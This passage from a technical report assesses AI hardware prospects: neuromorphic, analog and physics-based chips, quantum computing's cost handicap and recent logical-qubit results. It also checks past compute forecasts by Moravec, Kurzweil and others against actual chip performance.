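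Most of the gain comes from savings other than leaving the weights in place. In *利用物理特性实现存内计算*, the Chinese version of a commentary in *Science*, Zheng and Valov (2026) put the transfer of weights at about a quarter of the delay on a conventional computer. Removing that quarter alone would make the task only 1.33 times faster. The rest of the gain has to come from other changes, such as moving intermediate results less, doing arithmetic inside the memory and not having to search for the step size. Some of these depend on this particular kind of calculation, so the 478-fold figure is a poor guide to how the approach would perform on a language model. Zheng and Valov also ask whether the drift stays controllable over a wider range of temperatures, and how much error builds up over long use.

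### What NeuroBench standardizes

Developers of neuromorphic chips have often chosen their own tasks and units, such as synaptic operations per second or joules per answer, which makes their results hard to compare. NeuroBench, which a group of university and company laboratories proposed in 2023, is meant to fix this. Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026), in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, a study of how such chips could escape laws based on FLOP counts, describe three layers:

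- The task layer sets common problems, such as classifying images, recognizing gestures from event-based cameras and predicting sequences.
- The model layer allows both spiking networks and conventional networks converted to spikes, which helps separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the chip.
- The platform layer requires the same measurements from neuromorphic chips, GPUs and ordinary processors, including the delay, power and energy for each answer.

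Even when measured the same way, results on a small task may not represent results on a large one. Kashif and colleagues cite a result in which Loihi 2 used about 0.0025 millijoules to recognize a handwritten digit, compared with 10 to 30 millijoules on a GPU. The GPU used 4,000 to 12,000 times as much energy, a far larger gap than any in NorthPole's language model test. Recognizing one digit takes so little arithmetic that most of a GPU sits idle, while a large language model can keep it busy.

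### Digital, analog and physics-based chips

Loihi 2, SpiNNaker2, Darwin-III and NorthPole are all digital chips made of ordinary CMOS transistors. Mamaluy and colleagues argue that digital neuromorphic chips therefore cannot get past the limits of CMOS, and that their advantages come from doing fewer operations and moving less data. Published peak efficiencies fit this view. Katti and colleagues list SpiNNaker2 at 6.4 trillion operations per joule and the H100 at 5.65 trillion, or half that when it doesn't skip zeros. Sandia National Laboratories' *Brain-based computing for ND solutions* describes SpiNNaker2 chips as 18 times more efficient than GPUs. Such a large advantage would have to come mostly from the workload rather than from lower energy per operation.

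The CMOS limit applies only to operations that a chip performs. If 99 percent of a network's operations are unnecessary, a chip that skips them can do 100 times as much useful work per joule with the same transistors. The gain for large AI models depends on how many of their operations can be skipped, which depends on software as much as hardware.

Analog chips could use less energy per operation, a possibility that Ho and colleagues left out of their estimate of the CMOS limit. Mamaluy and colleagues estimate that switching one advanced transistor takes 30 to 50 attojoules (1 attojoule is 10^-18 joules), but a digital multiplication and addition takes thousands of switches. An analog circuit with two transistors and a capacitor could do the same calculation with a few movements of charge. The difficulty is that greater precision takes more energy. Katti and colleagues list HERMES, an IBM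 research chip that computes in phase-change memory, at 9.76 trillion operations per joule in its less precise mode and 2.48 trillion in its more precise mode. The more precise mode is slightly less efficient than the H100 at 8 bits without its shortcut.

Physics-based chips extend this idea beyond multiplication. An ordinary digital circuit uses energy to suppress noise, keep signals moving in one direction and make every part follow a clock. In *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs*, Aifer, Belateche and colleagues (2025) propose relaxing these requirements and letting a circuit's natural behavior do part of the calculation. For example, some AI programs need random numbers, and a circuit that fluctuates by itself can supply them. Other circuits settle into a low-energy state that represents a good solution to an optimization problem.

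Several members of the team work at Normal Computing, which develops such chips, but they explain that the benefits are limited. Under Amdahl's law, a chip that speeds up only a fraction x of a program's running time can make the whole program at most 1/(1 − x) times faster. Even an infinitely fast chip that handles 90 percent of the running time gives only a tenfold speedup. A similar limit applies to energy.

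### Whether any of these machines has trained a large model

None of these machines has been reported to train a large modern AI model. NorthPole only ran a 3-billion-parameter model that IBM had already trained on a trillion tokens at 16-bit precision, then trained further to recover the accuracy lost by lowering its numerical precision. The Peking chip also uses a network trained in advance. Zhejiang University reports that Darwin Monkey runs a DeepSeek-based model, but not that it trained one. Intel describes language models that learn continuously on neuromorphic hardware as a future possibility.

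Small-scale training is possible on neuromorphic chips. Loihi and SpiNNaker chips can adjust their own weights, and Kashif and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration of backpropagation, the standard training method for neural networks, on spiking hardware. But most neuromorphic chips rely on GPUs for training, according to Katti and colleagues. Mamaluy and colleagues judged in September 2026 that GPUs and similar chips still had the advantage for large models.

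These chips lose much of their efficiency when used for training. A common training method needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, because it also stores how each weight should change and averages of past changes. A 4-bit weight in a finished model needs half a byte. Training an 8-billion-parameter model this way would take 128 gigabytes, more than twice what the cores of a full NorthPole rack hold, plus memory for intermediate results. Training also changes the weights repeatedly, which is a problem for analog memory because memristors are hard to write precisely even once.

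Katti and colleagues think data centers are unlikely to install racks of neuromorphic chips alongside NVIDIA's GPUs in the near term. They see better prospects in sensors, drones and robots, which handle one stream of data at a time and have little power to spare. One insect-sized drone already uses a Loihi chip to fly by sight.

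## Quantum computers as hardware for AI

Spiking chips, in-memory chips and GPUs all do ordinary arithmetic in different ways. A quantum computer follows different rules, and for a few problems it needs far fewer steps than any known conventional method. But each step is much slower and more expensive, and for most AI calculations a quantum computer would not save enough steps to make up for this.

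### Qubits and error correction

A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. Until someone measures it, its state combines 0 and 1, with a number called an amplitude for each. The squared size of each amplitude is the probability of measuring that value. Describing 50 qubits takes 2^50 amplitudes, or about 10^15, but measuring them gives only 50 bits. A quantum algorithm therefore has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel before the measurement. Researchers know how to do this for some problems, such as factoring large numbers and simulating molecules, but not for computation in general.

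Qubits also make far more errors than transistors. Helios, a quantum computer made by Quantinuum, uses 98 electrically charged atoms as qubits. *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (2026) gives its typical error rate as about one in 1,250 two-qubit gates (basic operations on two qubits). A calculation with several thousand of these gates would rarely finish without an error.

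Error correction spreads one logical qubit over several physical qubits and repeatedly checks them for errors. The checks identify the errors without directly measuring the stored information, which would destroy it. A code's distance is the smallest number of physical errors that can change the logical qubit undetected. A code of distance 7 can correct any three errors. Greater distance gives better protection, but the number of physical qubits grows roughly with the square of the distance.

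### Getting data in and answers out

Many quantum algorithms for machine learning assume a quantum random access memory, or QRAM, which could look up many stored items at once in superposition. No practical QRAM exists. Without one, loading N items takes about N steps, which can cancel the quantum speedup.

Reading the answer is also a problem. The Harrow-Hassidim-Lloyd algorithm (HHL) solves a system of n linear equations in time that grows with the logarithm of n, while conventional methods take time proportional to n or more. But it stores the solution in the amplitudes of a quantum state, and reading out all n numbers takes about n repetitions. HHL is therefore useful mainly for finding a summary of the solution, such as an average. It also needs equations with few nonzero coefficients and solutions that do not change much when the data change slightly.

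### A handicap of ten trillion

Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap*, estimated how large a problem must be before a quantum computer solves it more cheaply than GPUs. They start from a handicap with three parts:

- Superconducting quantum gates are about 10^3 times slower than a GPU's floating-point operations.
- Error correction slows them by another factor of 10^2.
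- A dollar buys about 10^8 times more parallel operations on GPUs.

Together these make a factor of 10^13. Rental prices give the same result. IBM charged $1.60 per second for a 27-qubit processor. Such a machine runs at 2 million cycles per second, but error correction slows it 100-fold, to about 20,000 logical operations per second on each qubit. With several qubits working at once, a dollar buys roughly 10^5 operations. H100s rent for $2 to $4 an hour, so a dollar spent on them buys about 10^18 operations.

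Grover's algorithm, which searches an unsorted list, shows what this handicap means. A conventional computer has to check up to N items. Each step of Grover's algorithm adds about 1/√N to the amplitude of the right answer, so about √N steps are enough. The quantum computer breaks even when its smaller number of steps, multiplied by the handicap, equals the conventional number:

10^13 × √N = N

√N = 10^13

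N = 10^26

At this size, either machine would cost about $100 million to use. The quantum computer would need 10^13 sequential steps, which would take about 16 years at 20,000 steps per second. Gundlach and colleagues allow one month for this kind of calculation, so today's hardware would be too slow even where it was cheap enough.

The break-even size depends on the kind of speedup. In the table, the sizes for matrices and clustering apply the same handicap of 10^13.

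| Speedup | Example | Break-even size | Outlook in Gundlach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| N steps to √N | Searching for the best training settings | 10^26 options | Impractical for foreseeable AI problems |
| n^3 steps to n^2 | Multiplying two dense n × n matrices | 10^13 rows | After 2050 in almost every variation of the model |
| N steps to log N | Grouping similar items in a dataset | about 5 × 10^14 items | Possible only with QRAM and suitable data |

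Gundlach and colleagues expect quantum computers to have no meaningful effect on deep learning in the next decade or two without a breakthrough. Even with the hardware improvements they project, they find that a search for training settings would have to cover about 10^24 options for a quantum computer to break even with a classical one. The largest such search they know of tried several hundred. The matrices in Llama 3 405B, a large language model from Meta, have about 16,000 rows, almost a billion times fewer than a quantum computer would need to break even.

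Only the exponential speedup requires a dataset close to a realistic size. Datasets for language models contain about 10^13 tokens, and about six doublings would take them past the required 5 × 10^14. However, errors in QRAM might limit some algorithms to around 2^40 items, or about 10^12. Researchers have also found conventional algorithms fast enough to eliminate several supposed exponential speedups.

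According to *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026), OpenAI proved in November 2026 that the best possible conventional method for multiplying matrices with n rows takes a number of steps that grows as n^(9/4). Many computer scientists had expected n^2, which would have left the n^2 quantum method with no advantage. The quantum method instead keeps a long-term advantage of n^(1/4), but at a handicap of 10^13 it would break even only at 10^52 rows. It also gives approximate answers, and making the error ten times smaller takes ten times as long.

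### Which parts of the handicap could shrink

For a quadratic speedup, the break-even size is the square of the handicap, so cutting the handicap tenfold lowers the break-even size 100-fold. Removing all the overhead of error correction would lower it to 10^22. Improving all three factors 100-fold would lower it to 10^14.

Price has the most room to fall, because cloud rates for small prototypes are a poor guide to what mass-produced machines would cost. But if the price-performance of GPUs keeps improving by 32 to 49 percent a year, the handicap will grow 16- to 54-fold in ten years unless quantum computers also improve.

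Other types of qubit are mostly better than superconducting ones in one way but worse in another. Gundlach and colleagues report that the trapped-ion machine IonQ Aria takes half a millisecond per two-qubit gate, about 1,000 times longer than a superconducting machine, and costs about 1,000 times more per gate. Its lower error rate does not make up for this. Neutral-atom machines cost about a tenth as much per second as superconducting ones but are about ten times slower. Photonic machines might be faster, but too little is known about their other costs.

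The team varied the growth rates in its model and multiplied the algorithms' running times by factors from 10^-3 to 10^4. Adding qubits faster made little difference, since running time limits many of the algorithms before the number of qubits does. Faster gates helped matrix multiplication, though the gates would have to improve faster than Moore's law.

The handicap may even be too small, because it equates a quantum gate with a FLOP, although a single 8-bit multiplication takes more than 100 simple logic gates. It also treats each qubit on a 27-qubit chip as if it could be a logical qubit. By the team's own formula, even a weak error-correcting code of distance 3 uses 25 physical qubits per logical qubit, so the chip could hold only one logical qubit.

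### Saving memory by processing data as it arrives

Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026) proved in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* that a small quantum computer can do some learning tasks that would require exponentially more memory on a conventional machine. Their method, quantum oracle sketching, does not need QRAM because it never stores the dataset.

Suppose there are N items, each labeled 0 or 1, and an algorithm needs to flip the sign of the amplitude of every item labeled 1. Flipping a sign means rotating the amplitude's phase, a kind of angle, by π. The computer builds up these rotations from random samples:

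1. It receives one item and its label.
2. If the label is 1, it rotates that item's phase by πN/M, where M is the total number of samples it will use.
3. It discards the sample and waits for the next.

With a million items and 100 million samples, each rotation is π/100. Each item appears about 100 times, so the rotations for an item labeled 1 add up to about π. The qubits hold the combined effect of all the samples without storing the samples themselves.

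Random variation makes the result slightly wrong, and more samples reduce the error. An algorithm that uses the data Q times needs about NQ^2/ε samples to keep its total error below ε. The number grows with Q^2 because each use needs fresh samples and must also be more accurate. Zhao and colleagues proved that no method of this kind can do better.

The proof that conventional computers need more memory uses problems whose useful information is scattered across blocks of about N samples. A machine with S bits of memory can carry at most S bits from one block to the next. After M samples, it has crossed about M/N boundaries and carried at most SM/N bits. If a problem requires Q_C bits of information about the data, S × M must be at least about N × Q_C. Leaving aside the error term, a conventional machine given the same number of samples as the quantum computer needs at least Q_C/Q^2 bits of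 memory. For some problems, Q stays constant while Q_C grows almost in proportion to N.

The proof covers classification, solving linear equations and reducing data to its main patterns. It holds even if the conventional machine has unlimited time, as long as it gets no more samples. But it relies on specially constructed hard cases, so a conventional algorithm might need much less memory for an ordinary dataset.

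Zhao and colleagues also estimated the memory savings for real data, including film reviews and measurements of gene activity in single cells. With fewer than 60 logical qubits, their method matched conventional methods that used 10,000 to a million times as much memory, counting each qubit or stored number as one unit. They calculated these results on conventional computers because no quantum computer could run the full method. The savings are small in absolute terms. A million times 60 units is 60 million numbers, or about 240 megabytes at 32 bits each, and one H100 has more than 300 times that much memory.

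The method doesn't save time because the quantum computer still has to process every sample. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional machine with enough memory for the data takes a similar number of steps and may finish sooner, because its gates are faster. A quantum computer running 20,000 logical operations per second would take 16 years to perform even one operation for each of 10^13 samples. Many of the rotations can happen in any order, so a larger quantum computer might do some of them in parallel.

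Quantum Frontiers' *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI* gives a more dramatic comparison, in which 300 logical qubits outperform a conventional machine made from every atom in the observable universe. It adds that this advantage would require a universe-sized dataset and a matching amount of time, and that the results have no immediate use for large language models.

Current quantum computers are not built to work this way. In *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching*, Markidis (2026) notes that the qubits must hold their state while new samples keep arriving, but most cloud services accept a finished program and return the result. He tested a version that prepares all the rotations in advance by using it to match related DNA sequences. This version needed relatively few samples, but its programs were still too long for current machines.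 Preparing the rotations in advance also takes conventional memory, so the proven memory savings no longer apply.

### Logical qubits in 2026

Quantinuum has made its logical qubits much more reliable. *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026) reports an error rate of 4.6 × 10^-5 per logical qubit per round of error correction on the company's Helios computer. Operations on two logical qubits failed at a rate of 2.8 × 10^-4, about a third of the rate for a single physical two-qubit gate.

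In October 2026 Quantinuum announced a lower error rate with a different code. EconoTimes' *Quantinuum Records Three Failures in 580,000 Quantum Memory Checks* (2026) reports three failures in 580,000 rounds, or about five per million. With so few failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 15 per million. The test only stored information. It used 73 of the machine's 98 physical qubits, according to EconoTimes' *Quantinuum Reports Lower Helios Memory Errors, Higher Qubit Use* (2026). For gates between two logical qubits, Quantinuum had to use a smaller code of distance 5. EconoTimes' *Quantinuum Measures Two-Qubit Gate Errors at Distance 5 on Helios* (2026) reports an error rate of 7 × 10^-5 for these gates, about 11 times lower than for physical gates.

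Ivezic (2026) reports in *Quantinuum Color Code on Helios* that the error rate fell about 12-fold on average with each increase in code distance, from 3 to 5 to 7. The 10^13-step search would need an error rate below about 10^-13. If the 12-fold improvement continued, reaching that rate would take a distance of about 23 and roughly 800 physical qubits per logical qubit. Ivezic considers speed the main constraint now, and larger codes would not make the gates faster.

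IBM and the University of Chicago used more logical qubits in a calculation designed to be too hard for conventional computers. In July 2026, they announced that they had run a circuit with 70 logical qubits and 2,415 two-qubit gates in about 15 minutes. *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the encoding reduced errors to about a tenth of the physical rate. The machine used extra qubits to detect errors and discarded every run in which it found one, rather than correcting them. In an earlier experiment of this kind, it kept only 0.1 percent of the runs.

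The task was to produce random bit strings with the probabilities set by the circuit. Most of the circuit was Clifford gates, which conventional computers can simulate efficiently, so the team could measure how well the circuit worked. To make the calculation hard, the team added 468 T gates, which lack this property. Other researchers soon used conventional hardware to calculate the exact probabilities of all the machine's results. The team then posted a harder version with 64 qubits arranged in a ring and 314 T gates.

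That version's quantum advantage did not last long either. In November, Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*, reproduced the experiment on eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. They generated the same number of samples in 864 seconds, compared with 870 on the quantum computer. Their samples had a guaranteed fidelity, or closeness to the ideal result, of at least 0.908, compared with 0.349 for the quantum computer. They also reproduced the earlier 70-qubit experiment essentially exactly, in less time than the quantum computer had taken.

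Qiu and colleagues attribute the weakness of the 64-qubit version to the checks that made it verifiable. T gates could go only where they would not disturb the checks, which left few places early in the circuit. Only one of the 314 T gates was in the first 50 of the circuit's 73 layers, and T gates near the end add little work for a conventional computer. A different design might avoid this. Adding qubits would also help, because the method used for the 70-qubit experiment needs 256 gibibytes of memory per sample at 70 qubits and 1,000 times as much at 90.

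Researchers from Quantinuum and the bank JPMorganChase tested two algorithms with more practical aims, HHL and QAOA, in *Fault-tolerant execution of error-corrected quantum algorithms* (2026). QAOA, which looks for good solutions to optimization problems, did about as well with error correction as without it on up to eight logical qubits. The largest test used 12 logical qubits, made from 97 physical ones, and 2,132 physical two-qubit gates, and its results were better than random guessing. A problem with 12 yes-or-no choices has only 4,096 possible solutions, so a laptop could check them all. Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026) notes that the team used fault-tolerant components but did not establish fault tolerance for the whole calculation.

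### The Aaronson-Ambainis theorem

Better hardware will not produce a large speedup on every kind of problem. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, November 2026) shows that exponential speedups on yes-or-no questions require inputs with special structure. An AI system at the company Physical Superintelligence found the proof, and the proof checker Lean verified it.

The theorem counts queries, the number of times an algorithm reads a bit of its input. If a quantum algorithm answers a yes-or-no question with T queries, a conventional algorithm can estimate the quantum algorithm's probability of answering yes to within ε, on all but a fraction δ of possible inputs. It needs at most (4T)^8 × ε^-14 × δ^-8 queries. This bound grows polynomially with T, not exponentially.

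The proof treats the probability of answering yes as a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the input bits. Turturean showed that if such a polynomial varies much from input to input, at least one bit has a substantial influence on it. The conventional algorithm reads the most influential bit, substitutes its value into the polynomial and repeats. It stops when the remaining bits make little difference.

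This limit does not apply to factoring because Shor's algorithm looks for the period of a repeating sequence, and almost no random sequences repeat. Zhao and colleagues' memory advantage does not conflict with the theorem either, because their hard cases also have special structure. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, note that the limit does not cover search problems, which ask for a solution rather than a yes or no. For at least one such problem, a quantum computer has an exponential advantage even with random data.

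Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, rejects the claim that the proof ends hopes for quantum advantage (*Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, 2026). The proof rules out a kind of speedup that most experts already thought impossible, but leaves room for large polynomial speedups. For ten quantum queries, with ε and δ both at 0.1, Turturean's formula allows the conventional algorithm about 7 × 10^34 queries, although the number it needs may be far smaller.

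The data used to train AI are not random, so the theorem doesn't rule out a quantum speedup for learning from text or images. But the data would need structure that a quantum algorithm can use, and nobody has shown that text or images have it.

### What quantum progress would add to AI capacity

Quantum computers would add almost nothing to the world's capacity for ordinary arithmetic. A machine with 1,000 logical qubits, each performing 20,000 operations per second, would do 2 × 10^7 operations per second, 50 million times fewer than one H100. Progress in quantum hardware is therefore no reason to raise forecasts of FLOP/s.

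Quantum computers could still help AI systems with some jobs, such as simulating molecules or analyzing data from quantum experiments. Gundlach and colleagues cite evidence of an exponential advantage in learning from quantum experiments but doubt that it extends to language or images. Neural networks made of quantum gates have shown no clear advantage in recent benchmarks, and some are very hard to train because the signal that guides learning almost disappears.

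These benchmarks cover only networks small enough for conventional computers to simulate or for today's quantum machines to run. Deep learning advanced largely through experiments, and larger quantum computers would let researchers try methods they cannot analyze in theory. For AI capacity, a working QRAM or a large speedup for ordinary training would matter more than another tenfold reduction in error rates.

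## The record and the uncertainty of hardware forecasts

Forecasts of ordinary computing capacity go back to the 1970s, so some can now be checked against what happened. Forecasts that extended a steady trend in arithmetic speed have mostly come close, while those that expected the trend to speed up sharply or stop soon have missed by large factors. Exactly how close a forecast came often depends on the numerical precision at which speed is measured.

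### Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls estimating in the early 1970s that matching the brain would take about 10^12 operations per second. By the end of that decade, he thought a supercomputer could reach that speed in about 20 years, given the kind of effort that weapons laboratories put into computing. He was right about the hardware, since the fastest experimental machines of 1998 performed a few trillion instructions per second (Moravec, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, 1998). But by then he had raised his estimate for the brain to 10^14, so the machines were still far short of it.

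He also forecast when such hardware would be cheap. In the 1980s he expected 10^13 operations per second in a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he changed this to 10^14 in a $1,000 computer by about 2030, while Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) gave the 2020s as the date for cheap machines. Kurzweil was far more optimistic in his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, where he estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much around 2023. Computerwoche's *Ray Kurzweil it will be everything* gives a similar forecast of 10^16 for $1,000 in 2020.

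The table tests the $1,000 forecasts against an H100 at its 2023 price of about $30,000.

| Precision | FLOP/s per $1,000 | Share of Moravec's 10^14 | Share of Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 2.2 × 10^12 | 2% | 0.01% |
| 16 bits | 3.3 × 10^13 | 33% | 0.2% |
| 8 bits | 6.7 × 10^13 | 67% | 0.3% |

Moravec's forecasts have held up well. At 8 bits, the H100 reached two-thirds of his target seven years before the target date. The GB300's 2.33-fold advantage in performance per dollar would bring the 8-bit figure to about 1.6 × 10^14, past the target. His older $10,000 forecast came true even at 64 bits. In an interim check, Grace (2015) found that computing cost about three times what Moravec's extrapolation implied, at $3 rather than $1 for 10^9 FLOP/s, which she considered fairly consistent with it.

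Kurzweil's forecast was too high by a factor of 300 at 8 bits and 600 at 16 bits. Inflation since 2001 accounts for less than a factor of two. He expected calculations for neural networks to become at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones, but the H100, which is designed for neural networks, still falls far short of his forecast.

Kurzweil went wrong mainly by treating the 1990s as normal. In his formula, price-performance grows about 1.8-fold a year in 2000 and 2.1-fold a year by 2023. Epoch AI measured growth of 1.32-fold a year over the long term and 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Even without the acceleration, his rate for 2000 would have given a figure about 40 times too high at 16-bit precision.

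His date for supercomputers was much better. He expected one to reach 2 × 10^16 by 2010, and Sequoia, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had that peak speed in 2012. Laboratories can make up for slow progress in price-performance by buying a bigger machine, which a person with $1,000 cannot do.

Kurzweil argued that even large errors in estimating the brain's computing capacity would move his dates by only a few years. That holds if performance doubles every year, because a tenfold error then shifts the dates by 3.3 years. At 32 percent growth a year, the same error shifts them by more than eight years, so slower growth makes the dates much more sensitive to the disputed brain estimates.

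### The 2008 roadmap's dates

The 2008 roadmap for brain emulation gave two dates for 10^18 FLOP/s, its estimate for a spiking model of the brain. Extending the price trend of ordinary computers gave 2042, and extending the supercomputer trend gave 2019. The roadmap's table labels both as dates for $1 million of hardware, but the 2019 date makes sense only as a forecast for the fastest supercomputer. It matches a tenfold improvement every 3.7 years starting from Roadrunner's 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008. Roadrunner cost about $100 million, so on the same trend $1 million would not buy 10^18 FLOP/s until about 2026.

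Read that way, the roadmap's forecast was three years too early for 64-bit arithmetic, since Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, passed 10^18 FLOP/s in May 2022. For 16-bit arithmetic it was a year too late, since Oak Ridge's Summit had a peak above 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s in 2018. The 64-bit comparison is fairer because the roadmap measured supercomputers with Linpack, a test that uses 64-bit arithmetic.

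The choice of precision matters even more for newer machines. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* lists a rack of 72 Rubin chips at 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s for running models at 4 bits. At 64 bits, the same rack reaches 2.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, 1,500 times less.

The 2042 date looks too late for 16-bit arithmetic. A million dollars bought H100s capable of about 3.3 × 10^16 FLOP/s in 2023, and GB300s would raise that to about 8 × 10^16. At 32 percent growth a year, the remaining 13-fold improvement would take about nine years, until the mid-2030s. For 64-bit arithmetic, the date could easily be later than 2042, because chip designers now devote little space to that format. Lockwood lists Rubin at 3.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s for 64-bit arithmetic, half the H100's peak. Rubin can reach 2 × 10^14 on matrices by emulating 64-bit arithmetic with other operations.

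The roadmap did much worse on memory. It expected the 8 × 10^15 bytes for the spiking model to cost $1 million in 2019. In 2023, Constantin's *The Transistor Cliff* put ordinary memory at about $3 per gigabyte, or $24 million in total. The most advanced high-bandwidth memory cost $120 per gigabyte, or almost $1 billion for the model. Ordinary memory stores each bit as charge in a capacitor. Manufacturers have struggled to shrink the capacitors without losing the charge, and the long fall in prices stalled around 2010.

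### A forecast of efficiency by 2028

People have long predicted that chips would soon stop improving. *The pace of progress 4 years later* revisits a 2021 article that quoted NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, was finished. Huang was still saying this four years later.

A commenter on the original article estimated a 65 percent chance that standard AI chips would perform ten times as many operations per joule by 2028, and a 10 percent chance of a hundredfold improvement. The article's author was more pessimistic, because even transistor density would not quite grow tenfold by then. The commenter explained that manufacturing might contribute only a factor of two, and better circuits for low-precision matrix arithmetic another factor of five.

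The A100, NVIDIA's leading chip at the time, is a natural baseline. It performs 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s at 16 bits on 400 watts, or 7.8 × 10^11 FLOP/J. AgentWiki's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin* gives the Rubin chip's power as roughly 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts. The source is weak, but combining its figure with Wccftech's speeds gives a provisional score.

| Rubin's precision | FLOP/J | Multiple of the A100 at 16 bits |
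|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1.7–2.2 × 10^12 | 2.2–2.8 |
| 8 bits | 7.6–9.7 × 10^12 | 10–12 |
| 4 bits, for training | 1.5–1.9 × 10^13 | 19–25 |

The forecast is already roughly true at 8 bits but far from true at 16. The commenter expected much of the gain to come from low-precision circuits, so the lower-precision rows are closer to what the commenter meant. But the commenter cited a version of the A100 that draws 250 watts, and using it as the baseline divides every multiple by 1.6, which leaves only the 4-bit figure above ten. The 100-fold outcome is still distant at all of these precisions.

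### A forecast that memory would stop growth

Constantin considered a scenario in which AI is limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read and write its memory. Over 20 years, bandwidth had grown 30-fold and arithmetic speed 90,000-fold. She assumed that moving data already took about 2.5 months of a six-month training run and that developers would accept at most twice that. In this scenario, which she described as "getting GPT-5 in 2040", training compute could grow only 3-fold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040.

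OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Its name is weak evidence of how much compute it used, but at the 5-fold annual growth in Epoch AI's trend, compute triples in about eight months. The scenario failed partly because each chip comes with its own memory, so a developer who buys more chips also gets more total bandwidth. Bandwidth per chip has also grown faster than she assumed. Rubin's memory moves 22 terabytes per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. The H100's moves about 3.35, so bandwidth rose more than sixfold in four years, while the old trend would have doubled it.

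Constantin considered another scenario, which has held up much better. She thought compute might grow by two to three orders of magnitude by 2030 if the memory bottleneck loosened by a factor of ten or more.

### One trend line or several

Most of these forecasts extrapolate the trend in a single measure, such as operations per dollar. Some hardware researchers argued in 2026 that this method will work less well as AI chips diversify.

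They argue in part that peak speed overstates the work a chip does. Well-optimized training runs use about 35 to 50 percent of the peak, and poorly optimized ones may use only 10 to 20 percent. Better software or a better arrangement of chips can therefore add useful capacity without changing the chips' specifications. For example, an operator can use one group of chips to process users' prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and another to generate the answers, which takes a lot of memory bandwidth. But this source of growth is limited, because a system that already uses 40 percent of its peak can improve at most 2.5-fold. If the percentage stays the same, useful capacity grows at the same rate as peak capacity.

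The critics also argue that a FLOP means different things on different chips. FuriosaAI builds chips around tensor contractions, which operate on larger blocks of numbers than the matrix multiplications in a GPU. Etched builds the operations of one type of AI model directly into its circuits. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because tensor contractions still consist of countable multiplications and additions. The designs differ mainly in how much data they move per operation, so two chips with the same peak speed can take different amounts of time to finish the same job.

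Their point about memory is stronger. Common statistics track high-bandwidth memory, which sits outside the processor. A chip from Groq keeps its data in memory on the chip itself instead, so it would count as zero in those statistics even though it moves 150 terabytes per second, almost seven times Rubin's rate. NVIDIA now combines the two designs in a platform with both Rubin GPUs and Groq 3 chips, according to Tom's Hardware.

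The critics propose a separate growth model for each type of chip. An analyst would identify what currently limits the chip's design, manufacture and use in data centers, then estimate what would happen if engineers removed that limit. Groq's chips hold little data, so a large model needs many of them. Cerebras makes processors the size of a whole silicon wafer and depends on TSMC's ability to connect the parts of each wafer. GPUs lose the most to poor utilization.

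An invented example shows what such a model could detect. Suppose GPUs provide 99 percent of capacity and grow 2.5-fold a year, while a new design provides the other 1 percent and grows tenfold. After two years, total capacity is only 15 percent above the GPU trend, which is easy to mistake for noise. After three years it is 63 percent above, and the new design provides 39 percent of the total. Someone who tracked the new design separately would have had a warning two years earlier.

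Forecasting with a single trend line is defensible because the trend has continued through such changes before. Kurzweil plotted 49 machines from across the twentieth century, built from mechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and finally integrated circuits. Progress in each technology eventually slowed, but another took over and computing per dollar kept improving. A forecaster in 1940 could have extended the line without knowing that transistors would exist. However, the machines were famous ones, which biases the sample toward successes, and the growth rate was never constant. By Kurzweil's figures, computing per dollar doubled every three years before 1950 and about every year in the 1990s. The doubling time has since lengthened.

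Separate models for each type of chip would also need many more guesses about technologies with little history, and nobody has tested the proposed method on past data. Its proponents accept that GPUs will probably dominate until 2028. For the next few years, a single forecast for all chips combined is therefore the better starting point, with separate models as a check for designs growing unusually fast.

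### Putting a ceiling in the model

A trend line has no end, but physics sets limits on the energy efficiency of chips. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, handles this by slowing growth as hardware approaches a ceiling. It measures hardware efficiency, H, in FLOP per year for each dollar spent on hardware. An H100 provides about 10^18, and the default ceiling is 10^23. The usual growth rate is multiplied by

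(log H_max − log H) / (log H_max − log H_0)

where H_0 is the starting efficiency and H_max is the ceiling. The fraction is the share of the orders of magnitude still to go. It starts at 1, falls to 0.8 after one of the five orders of magnitude and reaches 0 at the ceiling.

The ceiling makes little difference at first. The table uses *GATE*'s initial growth rate of 27.5 percent a year, compounded continuously, and leaves out the model's other effects.

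| Ceiling, as a multiple of today's efficiency | Gain after 10 years | Gain after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.7-fold | 120-fold |
| 100,000 (default) | 11.5-fold | 360-fold |
| 10 million | 12.5-fold | 640-fold |
| None | 15.6-fold | 3,800-fold |

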